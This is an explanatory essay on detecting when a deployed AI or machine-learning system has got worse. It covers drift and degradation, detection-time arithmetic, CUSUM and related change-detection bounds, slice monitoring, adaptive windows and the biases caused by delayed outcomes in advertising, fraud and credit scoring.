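# When monitoring can quickly detect that a deployed AI system has got worse

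## What it takes to notice that a deployed AI system has got worse

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring how well it works after people have begun to use it. A system that did well in tests before release may do poorly months later because the world has changed, the users have changed, or the developer has changed the system itself. How soon anyone notices depends largely on feedback, meaning whether and when the people who run the system learn the results of its work.

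Online advertising gives fast feedback. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) describes a model at Twitter that estimated how likely a user was to click on a video ad. (CTR is the click-through rate, the share of displayed ads that users click.) The model trained continuously on fresh data, and a new version was deployed every ten minutes. Many clicks come within minutes, though some take an hour or even a day. Establishing that a user won't click takes longer, and the Twitter team waited up to nine hours before it counted an ad as ignored in its evaluations.

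A lender waits far longer to learn that its model has got worse, because borrowers who default do so over an extended period after they receive the money. *Comment*, a 2006 reply to the statistician David Hand on credit scoring, gives at least one year as the typical wait before a reasonable proportion of bad loans shows up. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives 12 to 36 months for credit scoring, compared with 30 to 180 days for fraud detection.

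### Drift and degradation

The click and the missed repayment are both *outcomes*. An outcome is whatever later shows whether an output was right. Machine-learning papers call it a label or ground truth. *Degradation* is a fall in the quality of a deployed system's results, whatever the cause. *Drift* is a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or surroundings, which may or may not make the results worse. Drift often leads to degradation, so the two are easy to confuse. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) attribute the gradual decline of deployed models in many cases to data drift, in which the inputs become different from the training data. They distinguish this from concept drift, a change in the relation between the inputs and what the model should predict from them.

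An invented example shows how the kinds of change differ. Suppose that a company uses a model to sort incoming email among its departments, and that the model misfiles 3% of short messages and 8% of long ones. With two kinds of input, the overall error rate is

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of the two kinds in the traffic and e₁ and e₂ are the error rates on each. If 80% of the messages are short, E is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 8%, or 4%.

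Suppose customers now start writing longer messages, until half of the messages are long. E rises to 5.5%, even though neither the model nor the right department for any message has changed. This data drift is harmful. If the model had misfiled 4% of both short and long messages, the same drift would have been harmless, because E would have stayed at 4% whatever the mix. Credit scorers aim for something like this. According to *Comment*, much of the value they add comes from anticipating shifts in the population and designing models that are relatively insensitive to them. *Comment* also notes that a tree model, which can follow finer patterns in the data, fits better than the simpler linear discriminant analysis but degrades faster.

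Concept drift can occur without any change in the inputs. Suppose the company moves refunds from its billing department to a new returns team. Customers send the same emails as before, but the model still files refund requests under billing, and its error rate on short messages goes from 3% to 6%. With the original mix of messages, E is now 6.4%. The developer can cause the same rise by releasing a worse version of the model, editing its instructions or introducing a fault into the software that feeds it. A monitor that looked only at the incoming messages would find nothing unusual in either case.

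Changes can also cancel each other out. If the error rate on long messages rises from 8% to 12% while their share of the traffic falls from 20% to 11%, the overall error rate E stays at almost 4%, although people who write long messages get worse service. The remedy is to measure *slices*, defined parts of the traffic such as one region, one model version or one type of request, as well as the total.

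Whether a team notices that a system has got worse also depends on the measure it uses. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) points out that a credit model can keep applicants in nearly the right order of risk while their true probabilities of default move away from the predicted ones. If the model predicts default rates of 2%, 4% and 8% for three groups of borrowers, and the actual rates are 4%, 8% and 16%, the order is still right, but a lender that set its interest rates by the predictions would lose money on all three groups. A measure of ranking such as AUROC, the chance that the model gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random non-defaulter, can understate such a change. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, does respond to it, but it also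 responds to a general rise in defaults that leaves the relation between applicants' features and their risk unchanged. A *baseline*, the measured performance with which a team compares later performance, therefore needs a stated measure, period and population.

### From an output to a confirmed alarm

The email example also illustrates the loop that leads from a bad output to a repair. The model files a message under billing. The software logs the message, the answer, the time, the model version and an identifier that will still work when the outcome arrives. Some hours later, a billing clerk forwards the message to returns. The monitoring software has to match this outcome with the logged output. After enough matches, it can compute a daily or weekly error rate, compare it with the baseline, and raise an alarm if the gap exceeds a threshold.

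People then have to work out what kind of change has occurred, because the repairs differ. Retraining on recent messages suits a company that has reorganised its departments, while a faulty release needs to be rolled back to the previous version. Repair also restarts the loop, because the repaired model is in effect a new one and somebody has to measure its baseline again.

Many real monitors cover only part of this loop. In the basic design that Naveed and colleagues describe, the monitor records inputs and predictions and measures deviation from expected behaviour. Outcomes are often unavailable while the system runs, so engineers use *proxies*, which are quantities available early that stand in for an outcome, such as a shift in the inputs or in the mix of predictions. As the email example showed, a shift in the inputs can be harmless, and quality can fall seriously without one.

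*Detection time* runs from the start of a degradation to a confirmed alarm. It has three parts, and a simple sum describes it reasonably well:

detection time = D + n/r + C

D is the *outcome delay*, the time between an output and the arrival of its outcome. The middle term is the time needed to gather evidence, where n is the number of outcomes the team needs to tell a real fall from bad luck and r is the number that arrive each day. The required n depends mainly on the size of the fall and on how many false alarms the team will tolerate. C is the time needed to confirm the alarm. Someone has to read a sample of the failed cases or wait for another batch of outcomes, because a broken log or an unusual week can look like a worse model.

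The table applies the sum to three invented systems, each of which needs 2,000 outcomes. All figures are in days.

| System | Outcomes per day | Outcome delay | Gathering 2,000 outcomes | Confirmation | Detection time | Detection time with ten times the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email sorter | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Hospital test reader | 10 | 2 | 200 | 5 | 207 | 27 |
| Loan model | 100 | 365 | 20 | 10 | 395 | 377 |

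The hospital is slow to detect a decline because it sees too few cases. Ten times as many, perhaps from pooling results with other hospitals, would cut its detection time from about seven months to four weeks. The same increase would barely help the lender, which spends most of its detection time waiting to see whether borrowers repay. This calculation is simplified, because real outcome delays vary from case to case. A borrower who defaults in the third month, for example, provides some evidence long before the year is out.

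### The conditions for quick detection

Quick detection requires an outcome that somebody can measure. Misfiled emails can be counted, but the effect of a strategy memo drafted by a chatbot may never be measurable, since nobody will learn what would have happened under different advice. The outcome should also be unambiguous, and even a loan default falls short of that. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* treats default as an operational proxy for credit risk rather than a direct measure of creditworthiness.

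Outcomes should arrive early, which depends partly on what the operator counts. An advertiser that counts clicks gets feedback immediately, whereas purchases often come much later, as *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) notes. There should also be enough outcomes to detect a fall of the size the team wants to catch. The system's own decisions should not hide or alter the outcomes. A lender that turns an applicant away, for example, never learns whether that person would have repaid. Finally, the baseline should be stable. Click rates change with the seasons and with new campaigns, so a fall in clicks may not mean that the model has got worse. Agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools, tend to meet several of these conditions poorly.

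Psychologists reached a similar list by asking when people can trust judgments based on experience. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, calls a learning environment "kind" if it gives people accurate and timely feedback. In a "wicked" environment, feedback is lacking or misleading, and people can become confident in responses that are quite inaccurate. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman, from a school sceptical of expert intuition, and Klein, from one that admires it, agreed that the likely quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. Klein's side could point to nurses in neonatal intensive care who recognised life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman's example was his own work assessing candidates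 for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could predict how each would do, and his sense of understanding each candidate did not weaken even when statistics from the training school indicated that his assessments had negligible validity.

The army case is only partly parallel to monitoring, because a monitoring team needs an estimate of an error rate and can get one by counting, without trained intuition. But it is a warning for operators who rely on their own impression that a system still works well. In the army case, the people closest to the decisions felt as certain as before, even after the outcomes came in and somebody did the comparison.

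Practitioners have described which of these conditions they find hardest to meet. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected their accounts for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published them in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. The team began with a review of 23 papers, which later grew to 87, and held three online workshops in April and May 2025 for 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from the NIST AI Consortium. (These figures add up to 216, but the publication gives the total as over 250.) Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes and are only nearly verbatim. The report is good evidence of what practitioners worry about, especially with generative AI, but it doesn't include measured detection times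 or a count of deployed systems that lack a baseline.

Checking whether a system has got worse is part of what Rao and colleagues call functionality monitoring. One barrier is missing ground truth. Participants complained of a lack of high-quality reference data, and according to a paper the team cites, outcomes after deployment are often late, costly or entirely unavailable. Without a reliable reference, an evaluator often cannot decide whether a language model's answer is correct. The team also lists baselines and thresholds as a gap, its term for an area that has had too little attention. One participant asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and others wanted agreed "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction.

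Some falls in quality show up only over a longer period of observation, which may require additional logging. Detecting drift was still an open problem for the participants, one of whom asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Another wondered how monitoring for drift is affected when a team intervenes soon after the monitor finds something. This is difficult because a team that adjusts its system every week has only a week of results from any one version to use as a baseline. Participants also said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly.

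## How many outcomes a detector needs before it can raise an alarm

The number of outcomes n in the detection-time sum depends on how far chance alone can move the results. An email sorter that misfiles 5% of its messages and gets 1,000 outcomes a day averages 50 errors a day, but on most days the count falls between about 36 and 64. If the error rate rises to 7%, the average rises to 70.

If the company raises an alarm on any day with at least 64 errors, it will catch the rise on about four days in five, but it will also have a false alarm about every five weeks while nothing is wrong. With a limit of 71 errors, false alarms come less than once a year, but the rise sets off the alarm on slightly fewer than half of the days. The same trade-off applies to any detector with a threshold. A lower threshold brings faster detection and more frequent false alarms (*Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold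 Determination*, 2025).

Statisticians describe this trade-off with two averages. The *false-alarm interval* (called the average run length in the technical literature) is the average time, or number of outcomes, between alarms when nothing has changed. The *expected delay* is the average number of outcomes between a real change and the alarm.

A daily count also discards evidence, because it restarts from zero each morning. Three days in a row with 62 errors each would be a strong sign of trouble, but none of them reaches the limit of 64.

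### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, carries the evidence forward. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954, when the main use for such methods was quality control in factories. The operator chooses two error rates, the baseline and a worse rate that the detector should catch. For each outcome, the detector then works out how much more probable that outcome would be at the worse rate than at the baseline, and takes the natural logarithm. This number is the log-likelihood ratio. The detector adds it to a running sum S, which it never lets fall below zero:

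new S = max(0, old S + ln(probability at the worse rate / probability at the baseline))

A wrong output is four times as probable at the worse error rate of 20% as at the baseline of 5%, so it adds ln 4, or 1.39. A right output is slightly less probable at the worse rate (80% against 95%), so it subtracts 0.17. The table shows an invented sequence of 17 outputs, with an alarm threshold of 3.

| Output | Result | Change to the sum | Sum afterwards |
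|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | right | −0.17 each | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| 4 to 12 | right | −0.17 each | 0 |
| 13 | wrong | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| 14 | right | −0.17 | 1.21 |
| 15 | wrong | +1.39 | 2.60 |
| 16 | right | −0.17 | 2.43 |
| 17 | wrong | +1.39 | 3.82 (alarm) |

The single error at output 3 does not raise an alarm, because nine correct outputs cancel it. Three errors within five outputs push the sum over the threshold. Without the floor at zero, a system that had worked well for a year would have a large negative sum, and a new fault would have to cancel all of it before the alarm could sound. CUSUM also needs little memory. Wang and Xie (2022) point out in *Sequential change-point detection* that the software only has to store the current sum, not the past outcomes.

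Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, explain why the sum behaves differently before and after a change. While the system still makes 5% errors, the average step is 0.05 × 1.39 − 0.95 × 0.17, or about −0.09, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. Once the error rate is 20%, the average step is 0.2 × 1.39 − 0.8 × 0.17, or about +0.14, so the sum climbs until it crosses any threshold. They also show that with a threshold of h, the false-alarm interval is at least eʰ outcomes. The threshold of 3 in the table guarantees only about 20 outcomes between false alarms, which is far too few for real use. A threshold of 11.5 guarantees about 100,000, and the sum needs at least nine wrong outputs to reach it.

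### The Lorden bound

In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden proved a limit on how quickly any detector can work. If γ is the false-alarm interval, then as γ becomes very large the expected delay is at least about

n = ln γ / KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the results after the change and the results before it. It measures the average evidence that each outcome supplies once the change has happened, in units called nats. For outcomes that are simply right or wrong, with an error rate that goes from p to q,

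KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For a rise from 5% to 20% this comes to 0.14, the amount by which the CUSUM sum climbed at each step. The bound means that a detector must collect ln γ nats before it can raise an alarm, and it collects KL nats per outcome. CUSUM approaches this limit as γ grows. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (Wu, Diao and colleagues, 2023) cites a stronger result, that for any given false-alarm interval no detector has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM, provided that CUSUM's assumptions hold.

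The next table uses γ = 100,000, so ln γ is 11.5. At 1,000 outcomes a day, this value of γ means one false alarm every 100 days.

| Error rate before and after | Evidence per outcome (nats) | Outcomes needed | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 0.14 | 82 | 2 hours |
| 5% to 10% | 0.021 | 560 | 13 hours |
| 5% to 7% | 0.0038 | 3,060 | 3 days |
| 5% to 6% | 0.00099 | 11,600 | 12 days |
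| 1% to 3% | 0.013 | 870 | 21 hours |
| 30% to 32% | 0.00094 | 12,200 | 12 days |

The size of the fall in quality matters most. For small changes KL is roughly (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), so a rise in the error rate that is half as large takes about four times as many outcomes to detect. The baseline error rate also matters. A rise of two percentage points is fairly easy to detect in a system that makes 1% errors and hard to detect in one that makes 30%, because the second system's results vary more by chance. Making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens every delay in the table by only a fifth, because a tenfold increase in γ adds just 2.3 to ln γ.

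These figures are for planning, and they are less exact than they look. The bound is asymptotic, meaning that it becomes accurate only as γ grows without limit, and for small changes 100,000 isn't large enough. The figures do describe fairly well a CUSUM with its threshold at 11.5, where Flynn and Yoo's guarantee applies. Their upper limit on its worst-case expected delay works out at about 102 outcomes for the rise to 20% and 3,620 for the rise to 7%. But the guarantee is very cautious. For the rise to 7%, a threshold of 11.5 really gives a false-alarm interval of tens of millions of outcomes. A team could lower the threshold to between 5 and 6 and still have only one false alarm per 100,000 outcomes. A standard approximation, which treats the sum as a continuous random walk, then puts the expected delay at about 1,300 outcomes, or little more than a day. (This is also why the daily limit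 of 71 errors can catch the same rise in about two days.)

To find such a threshold, a team needs plenty of data from a period when nothing changed. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how to do this for detectors that track the quality of a language model's answers through a long dialogue. The researchers tried a range of thresholds using only dialogues without a change, and kept the most sensitive one whose false alarm rate stayed within a set limit.

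The simple form of the bound also assumes that outcomes are independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that this is hard to justify for deployed language models, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed results back into later prompts. Dependence can make a detector much slower. In an extreme case, each customer sends ten messages on the same subject, and the sorter files all ten correctly or all ten wrongly. Each customer then provides only one independent outcome, so the team would need 30,600 messages to get 3,060 of them. If the team counted every message separately, one customer whose messages were misfiled would add ten errors to the sum at once, and there would be many more false alarms.

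### Faults that hit a small part of the traffic

A serious fault can barely change the overall error rate if it affects few requests. Suppose errors rise from 5% to 20% in only 0.8% of traffic, the share of requests affected by one fault in Anthropic's Claude models. The overall error rate rises from 5% to 5.12%. Each outcome then provides about 0.000015 nats of evidence, and the formula gives 765,000 outcomes, which would take more than two years to collect at 1,000 a day.

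If the team lowered the threshold until false alarms actually came every 100,000 outcomes, the expected delay would drop to about 40,000 outcomes. But alarms would then come only about two and a half times as often after the fault as before it, so a single alarm would be very weak evidence of a fault.

If the team logs the affected slice separately, it needs 82 outcomes from that slice, which take about 10,300 total requests, or ten days, to collect. The gain is so large because the approximation for KL contains a square. When a fault affects a share s of the traffic, the number of requests needed grows roughly as 1/s² if the team watches only the total, and as 1/s if it watches the slice.

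Nobody knows beforehand which slice of traffic a fault will hit. Suppose a team divides its traffic into 125 equal slices by customer group and gives each slice a detector that raises a false alarm about once per 100,000 outcomes in that slice. Together, these detectors would produce about one false alarm per 100,000 requests, no more than a single such detector would produce on all the traffic. But a fault in one model version may be spread evenly over all the customer groups, so the team also has to divide the traffic by version, language, type of request and so on. With ten such divisions of 125 slices each, the team runs 1,250 detectors and gets a false alarm about every ten days instead of every 100.

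It can restore the old rate if it raises each detector's interval to a million outcomes. That increases the evidence needed from 82 outcomes in the slice to 99, and the total from 10,300 requests to about 12,400. For a large fault in a small slice, this is a modest increase. Investigating each false alarm takes people's time, though, and detection will be slow in a slice with very few requests, whatever the threshold.

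*Optimal Parallel Sequential Change Detection under Generalized Performance Measures* (2022) warns that running a detector independently on each of many streams is often a poor idea. One reason, shown by Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, is that a long average wait before a false alarm on each stream doesn't limit the proportion of alarms that are false. If no stream ever changes and the operator waits for the first alarm, that alarm is certain to be false, even if it takes 10,000 observations on average to arrive.

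Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore measure error relative to the expected length of monitoring. They also describe a procedure that pools evidence across streams, so each stream needs less evidence of its own when several look suspicious together. In their simulations with fixed change times, it detected more of the true changes, and detected them sooner, than a time-adjusted version of CUSUM. They also compare it with methods that raise one general alarm without identifying which streams changed. Such methods can be faster, because identifying the streams takes more evidence. A team could reasonably use a general alarm to start an investigation and the slices to decide where to look.

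### Signals that carry more evidence

A right-or-wrong outcome carries little information, and detection can be much faster when each observation carries more. For example, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) treats the point at which a language model starts to make things up as a change to detect while the model is still writing. Each observation is a token, which is a word or piece of a word. For each token, the detector received 33 measurements, including the probability that the model had given it. The test data were 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked the hallucinated passages, and 943 of the answers contained at least one.

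Itkin estimated that each hallucinated token supplies about 3.5 nats of evidence, more than 900 times as much as an outcome in the 5%-to-7% example. With a false-alarm interval of 100 tokens, the bound is ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. A different estimation method gave 2.8 nats, which makes the bound about 1.6 tokens.

Real detectors fell far short of this. At a false-alarm interval of 100 tokens, they caught from less than a third to about two-fifths of hallucinations, depending on the detector, and the best took 11 to 13 tokens to react to those they caught. When Itkin counted all the tokens left in the answer as the delay for each miss, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens. This interval also allows frequent false alarms, roughly one for every sound answer, since a typical answer is about 120 tokens long.

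Most of the gap arose because the best detector condensed the 33 measurements into a single score, which carried only 0.78 nats per token. By the same formula, that implies a delay of 5.9 tokens. The score was also strongly correlated from one token to the next, so the assumption of independence failed. Switching from a linear to a non-linear score saved about 13 tokens of delay, more than the 4 to 5 saved by using CUSUM's running sum.

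This experiment concerns a change within one answer, but the same arithmetic applies to degradation, which is a change across many answers. It gives teams a reason to record more than whether each answer was right or wrong. For example, counting the sentences that users rewrite in each draft may reveal a decline sooner than counting rejected drafts, provided that rewriting reflects quality.

### When the size of the change is unknown

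CUSUM needs an estimate of the error rate after the system gets worse, which nobody knows in advance. *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models* (Wu and Yang, 2016) shows how a wrong guess affects the detector. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, because it depends only on how the system behaves before the change. Detection takes longer, because the average evidence per outcome falls by the divergence between the true new distribution and the guessed one.

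In the email example, guessing too high is much worse than guessing too low. Suppose the company expects the error rate to rise to 20% and it actually rises to 7%. The average step is then 0.07 × 1.39 − 0.93 × 0.17, or about −0.06, so the sum keeps returning to zero and the detector will hardly ever raise an alarm. The same is true of any rise to less than about 11%. If the company instead expects 7% and the error rate rises to 20%, the detector needs about 230 outcomes, compared with 82 for a correct guess, but this still takes only a few hours. Setting the detector for the smallest drop in performance worth catching, one of the options Wang and Xie give, is therefore safer.

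Underestimating the baseline error rate can cause a false alarm. An estimate from 1,000 outcomes can easily be off by a percentage point. If the company believes its baseline is 5% when the true rate is 6%, a CUSUM set to detect a rise to 7% will drift slowly upwards and eventually raise an alarm even though the error rate hasn't changed.

Several methods avoid relying on a single guess about the size of the change. Wang and Xie describe running several CUSUMs in parallel, each set for a different change, and adaptive versions that estimate the new distribution as data arrive. The generalized likelihood ratio method considers every possible starting time and finds the change that best fits the data. This takes more computation as the record grows, so in practice the software usually searches only a recent window. If the window is too short, the detector can't accumulate enough evidence of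 a small change.

*Adaptive windows* change length depending on the data. The best-known method is ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, which *A Sysmon Incremental Learning System for Ransomware Analysis and Detection* (2025) describes as part of a system that detects malicious software. ADWIN keeps a window of recent outcomes, which grows as long as the results look stable. It compares the average of the older part of the window with that of the newer part, and when they differ by more than chance would explain, it signals a change and shrinks the window. The operator doesn't have to specify an error rate before or after the change, but the method does need outcomes.

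ADWIN's delay also scales in much the same way as CUSUM's. According to *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026), the number of outcomes ADWIN needs after a change is proportional to one over the square of the shift in the error rate. ADWIN adds a little more delay because it runs its comparison only at fixed intervals. If it checks every 32 outcomes, the wait for the next check can be up to 31 outcomes.

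### Gradual changes

The examples so far assume that quality falls suddenly. If the email sorter's error rate instead rises gradually from 5% to 7% over 30 days, a CUSUM set to detect that rise, with a threshold of 11.5, will usually raise an alarm on about day 24, compared with three days for a sudden change. For the first two weeks, the error rate is below 6%, closer to the 5% baseline than to 7%, so the sum has no upward trend.

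ADWIN can do worse. *When to Retrain* (2026) tested it as a trigger for retraining models on streams of data. In one phase of the study, which repeated each setting with three random seeds, ADWIN triggered no retraining in 27 settings with gradual drift when the model also updated itself after every example, because the constant updates kept the errors too steady for the statistical test. When the model stayed fixed, its errors visibly climbed, but ADWIN still used only 30% of the retraining that the budget allowed, because a slow rise never produced a sharp contrast between the older and newer parts of the window. Results for sudden drift varied by seed, with no detections in some runs and the full budget used in others. These results cover only one detector used to decide on retraining, and they don't show that gradual degradation is undetectable. A comparison with a fixed baseline from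 before the drift would have had a growing gap to detect.

The length of the window involves a similar compromise, though a team can run a small window and a large one together. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that small windows suit sudden changes but may miss gradual ones, and that large windows can be more accurate but may miss rapid changes.

Published detection delays for gradual drift also depend on when the count starts. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) measures an acceptable delay from the end of the drift, however long the drift took. An alarm on day 31 of the email sorter's decline would be one day late by that convention, but 31 days late if counted from the start of the decline.

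### Tests that allow continuous checking

An ordinary significance test assumes that the amount of data is fixed beforehand and checked once, but monitoring teams check every day. If a team tests each day's outcomes at the usual 5% level, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. CUSUM's false-alarm interval already accounts for repeated checks. However, the simple version needs known distributions and independent outcomes, and a team monitoring a chatbot may have neither.

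In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) developed a family of sequential tests that assume much less. An e-detector is a running measure of the evidence for a change. If nothing has changed, its expected value when the operator stops is at most the expected number of observations by then, whatever the stopping rule. Raising an alarm when the measure reaches 1,000 therefore guarantees an average of at least 1,000 observations between false alarms. The observations may depend on one another, and the baseline may vary within a stated range.

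Their demonstration used eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. They assumed that the team's chance of winning each game, given everything that had happened before, was at most 49% until some unknown date, and looked for a lasting rise to 51% or more. Since they didn't know how large the rise would be, they combined 69 detectors, each suited to a different size of rise. With a guaranteed false-alarm interval of 1,000 games, or more than 12 seasons, the method raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned to the team. A monitoring team could use the same method to look for a fall in the share of correct outputs. It would state the highest error rate it regards as normal, and wouldn't need to know the exact rate.

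Some operators want a stronger guarantee, such as a 5% chance of any false alarm over the whole life of the system. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) points out that a constant threshold can't provide this, because the probability of a false alarm approaches 100% as monitoring goes on. The paper instead proposes a threshold that rises slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of outcomes. With one choice of settings, the CUSUM threshold for a 5% lifetime risk is about 26.5 after 100,000 outcomes, compared with 11.5 for the constant threshold in the earlier examples. Detecting a rise in errors from 5% to 7% at that point would take about 7,000 outcomes instead of 3,060, or a week instead of three days.

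## Outcomes that arrive late

A detector such as CUSUM can only add up outcomes that have arrived. Suppose a model gets worse on 1 March and every outcome takes 60 days. Until the end of April, every outcome that arrives is from a case before the change, so a detector that relies on outcomes alone can't detect the change until then at the earliest. More traffic can't shorten this wait, because it only speeds up the gathering of evidence once outcomes from after the change begin to arrive.

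More traffic also means that the lender makes more loans with the worse model before monitoring detects the decline. For the invented loan model in the first section, detection takes 395 days at 100 loans a day, during which the lender makes 39,500 loans. At 1,000 loans a day, detection takes 377 days and the lender makes 377,000 loans.

When delays vary from case to case, the earliest that monitoring can detect a change depends on the shortest delay rather than the average one. A bank that handles millions of payments a day may receive enough fraud reports within 24 hours to notice a sudden change, even if most reports take weeks. But those first reports are only a small share of the total, so the bank needs to know how many more to expect.

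### How long outcomes take

The sale that follows a click on an ad comes hours or days later, according to *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017). *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui, Morishita and colleagues, 2020) measured this delay in public data from the advertising company Criteo. About 30% of conversions (purchases or other actions that the advertiser wants) came within an hour of the click, half took more than a day, and 13% took more than two weeks.

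The delay depends on the seller. In *MTL-MHOL* (2026), the longest delays for two companies were about 22 and 18 hours. The delay also depends on when the advertiser stops counting. According to *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (2021), advertisers set this limit anywhere from 2 hours to 90 days after the click. A shorter limit brings complete results sooner but leaves out customers who act after it.

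*Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) estimates how much information an advertiser gains by waiting. In Criteo's records of about 16 million clicks, the initial uncertainty about whether a click will lead to a conversion is about 0.53 nats. Conversions that arrive within 12 hours remove 0.24 nats of it, and those that arrive within 30 days remove 0.52, so waiting 60 times as long only slightly more than doubles the information gained.

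Fraud takes longer to come to light. A bank often learns that its model missed a fraudulent card payment when the customer reads a statement and disputes the charge, and customers typically have one to three months to do so. Loan defaults take even longer, at one to three years.

A medical outcome may be a laboratory result that arrives within days or an illness that appears years later. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, consider models that predict whether someone will seek treatment for a mental-health condition. They suggest that it may take weeks, months or longer to learn whether the person did, though they don't measure this delay.

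### Why recent results look better or worse than they are

While some outcomes are still missing, a chart of recent results is wrong in a predictable direction. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, describe the effect for ads at the Chinese video company Kuaishou:

rate recorded so far = final rate × F

F is the share of eventual conversions that have arrived by a given time after the click.

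The same formula applies to fraud. Suppose a bank's model misses 200 fraudulent payments a month. Half of the customers' reports arrive within 30 days, 80% within 60 days and all of them within 90. In June the model gets worse and misses 300. At the end of July, the bank charts the missed fraud that customers have reported so far. For simplicity, the table dates every payment to the last day of its month.

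| Month of payment | Age of payments (days) | Fraud the model missed | Reported so far | Reported within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 120 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| April | 90 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| May | 60 | 200 | 160 | 100 |
| June | 30 | 300 | 150 | 150 |

The reports received so far fall by a quarter between April and June, even though missed fraud rose by half. If the model had stayed the same, the June figure would be 100, and missed fraud would appear on the chart to have halved.

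With ads, the bias is in the opposite direction because the missing outcomes are successes. Ktena and colleagues found that a model underestimates click rates if its training data count every ad as ignored until someone clicks on it. They tested corrections for a week, each on 1% of Twitter's traffic. The best one earned 55% more revenue per thousand requests than the uncorrected method. The test didn't account for advertisers' budgets, so the gain in normal operation could differ. Waiting for complete data was unattractive because internal results at Twitter indicated that even a five-minute delay in updating the model could be very damaging.

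Two delays can also bias recent data in opposite directions. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, studied the Chinese shopping app Taobao, where customers may return a purchase weeks later. The share of recent clicks that lead to a purchase looks too low because some purchases haven't happened yet, and the share of recent purchases that customers keep looks too high because some refunds haven't happened yet.

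Suppose 10% of clicks lead to a purchase and customers return 20% of what they buy, so 8% of clicks end in a sale that lasts. After a day, with 60% of the purchases and none of the refunds recorded, the measured rate is 6%. A few days later, with 95% of the purchases and a tenth of the refunds recorded, it is 9.3%. It then falls to 8% as the remaining refunds come in. A team comparing last week with last month could see an improvement or a decline, depending on the day it looked.

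Luo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting sales that would not be refunded. A model that predicted purchases and refunds separately overestimated the total by 4%, while one that predicted those sales directly overestimated it by 24%.

### Comparing cases of the same age

The simplest remedy is to compare each group of cases at the same age. For this reason, the last column of the fraud table includes only reports that arrived within 30 days of the payment. Its values are 100, 100, 100 and 150, so the bank can see the rise at the end of July, two months before the June reports are complete.

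Comparing earlier leaves the bank fewer reports to count, which makes small changes harder to detect. A monthly count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10 in either direction, so 150 is clearly unusual. But a 10% rise in missed fraud would add only 10 reports, which could easily be chance. The bank can compare counts at 30 days to catch large changes and again at 90 days to catch smaller ones.

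An equal-age comparison can still mislead if reporting speeds up or slows down. Suppose the bank adds a fraud button to its app, and 75% of reports now arrive within 30 days instead of 50%. The 30-day count rises from 100 to 150, as it did when the model got worse. Li and colleagues make the same point about ads, noting that early outcomes alone are not enough to tell a low final rate from slow arrival. The bank can settle the question by waiting for the complete count, or it can check whether customers have changed how they report fraud.

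People whose outcomes arrive early may also differ from the rest. On Taobao, Luo and colleagues found that users who often bought what they clicked on also bought sooner, and that users with high refund rates asked for refunds sooner. Comparing outcomes after only a short wait gives these users more weight than they have in the final result, so it can miss a decline that mainly affects slower customers.

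### Modelling the delay

Alternatively, the bank can estimate the final count by dividing the reports so far by the share it expects to have arrived. For May this gives 160/0.8, or 200, and for June 150/0.5, or 300. This uses every available report and works for cases of any age, but it magnifies chance variation in recent ones. If 5% of reports arrive within three days, the bank can expect about 10 of an eventual 200 by then, give or take 3, so its estimate of the final count could easily range from 140 to 260.

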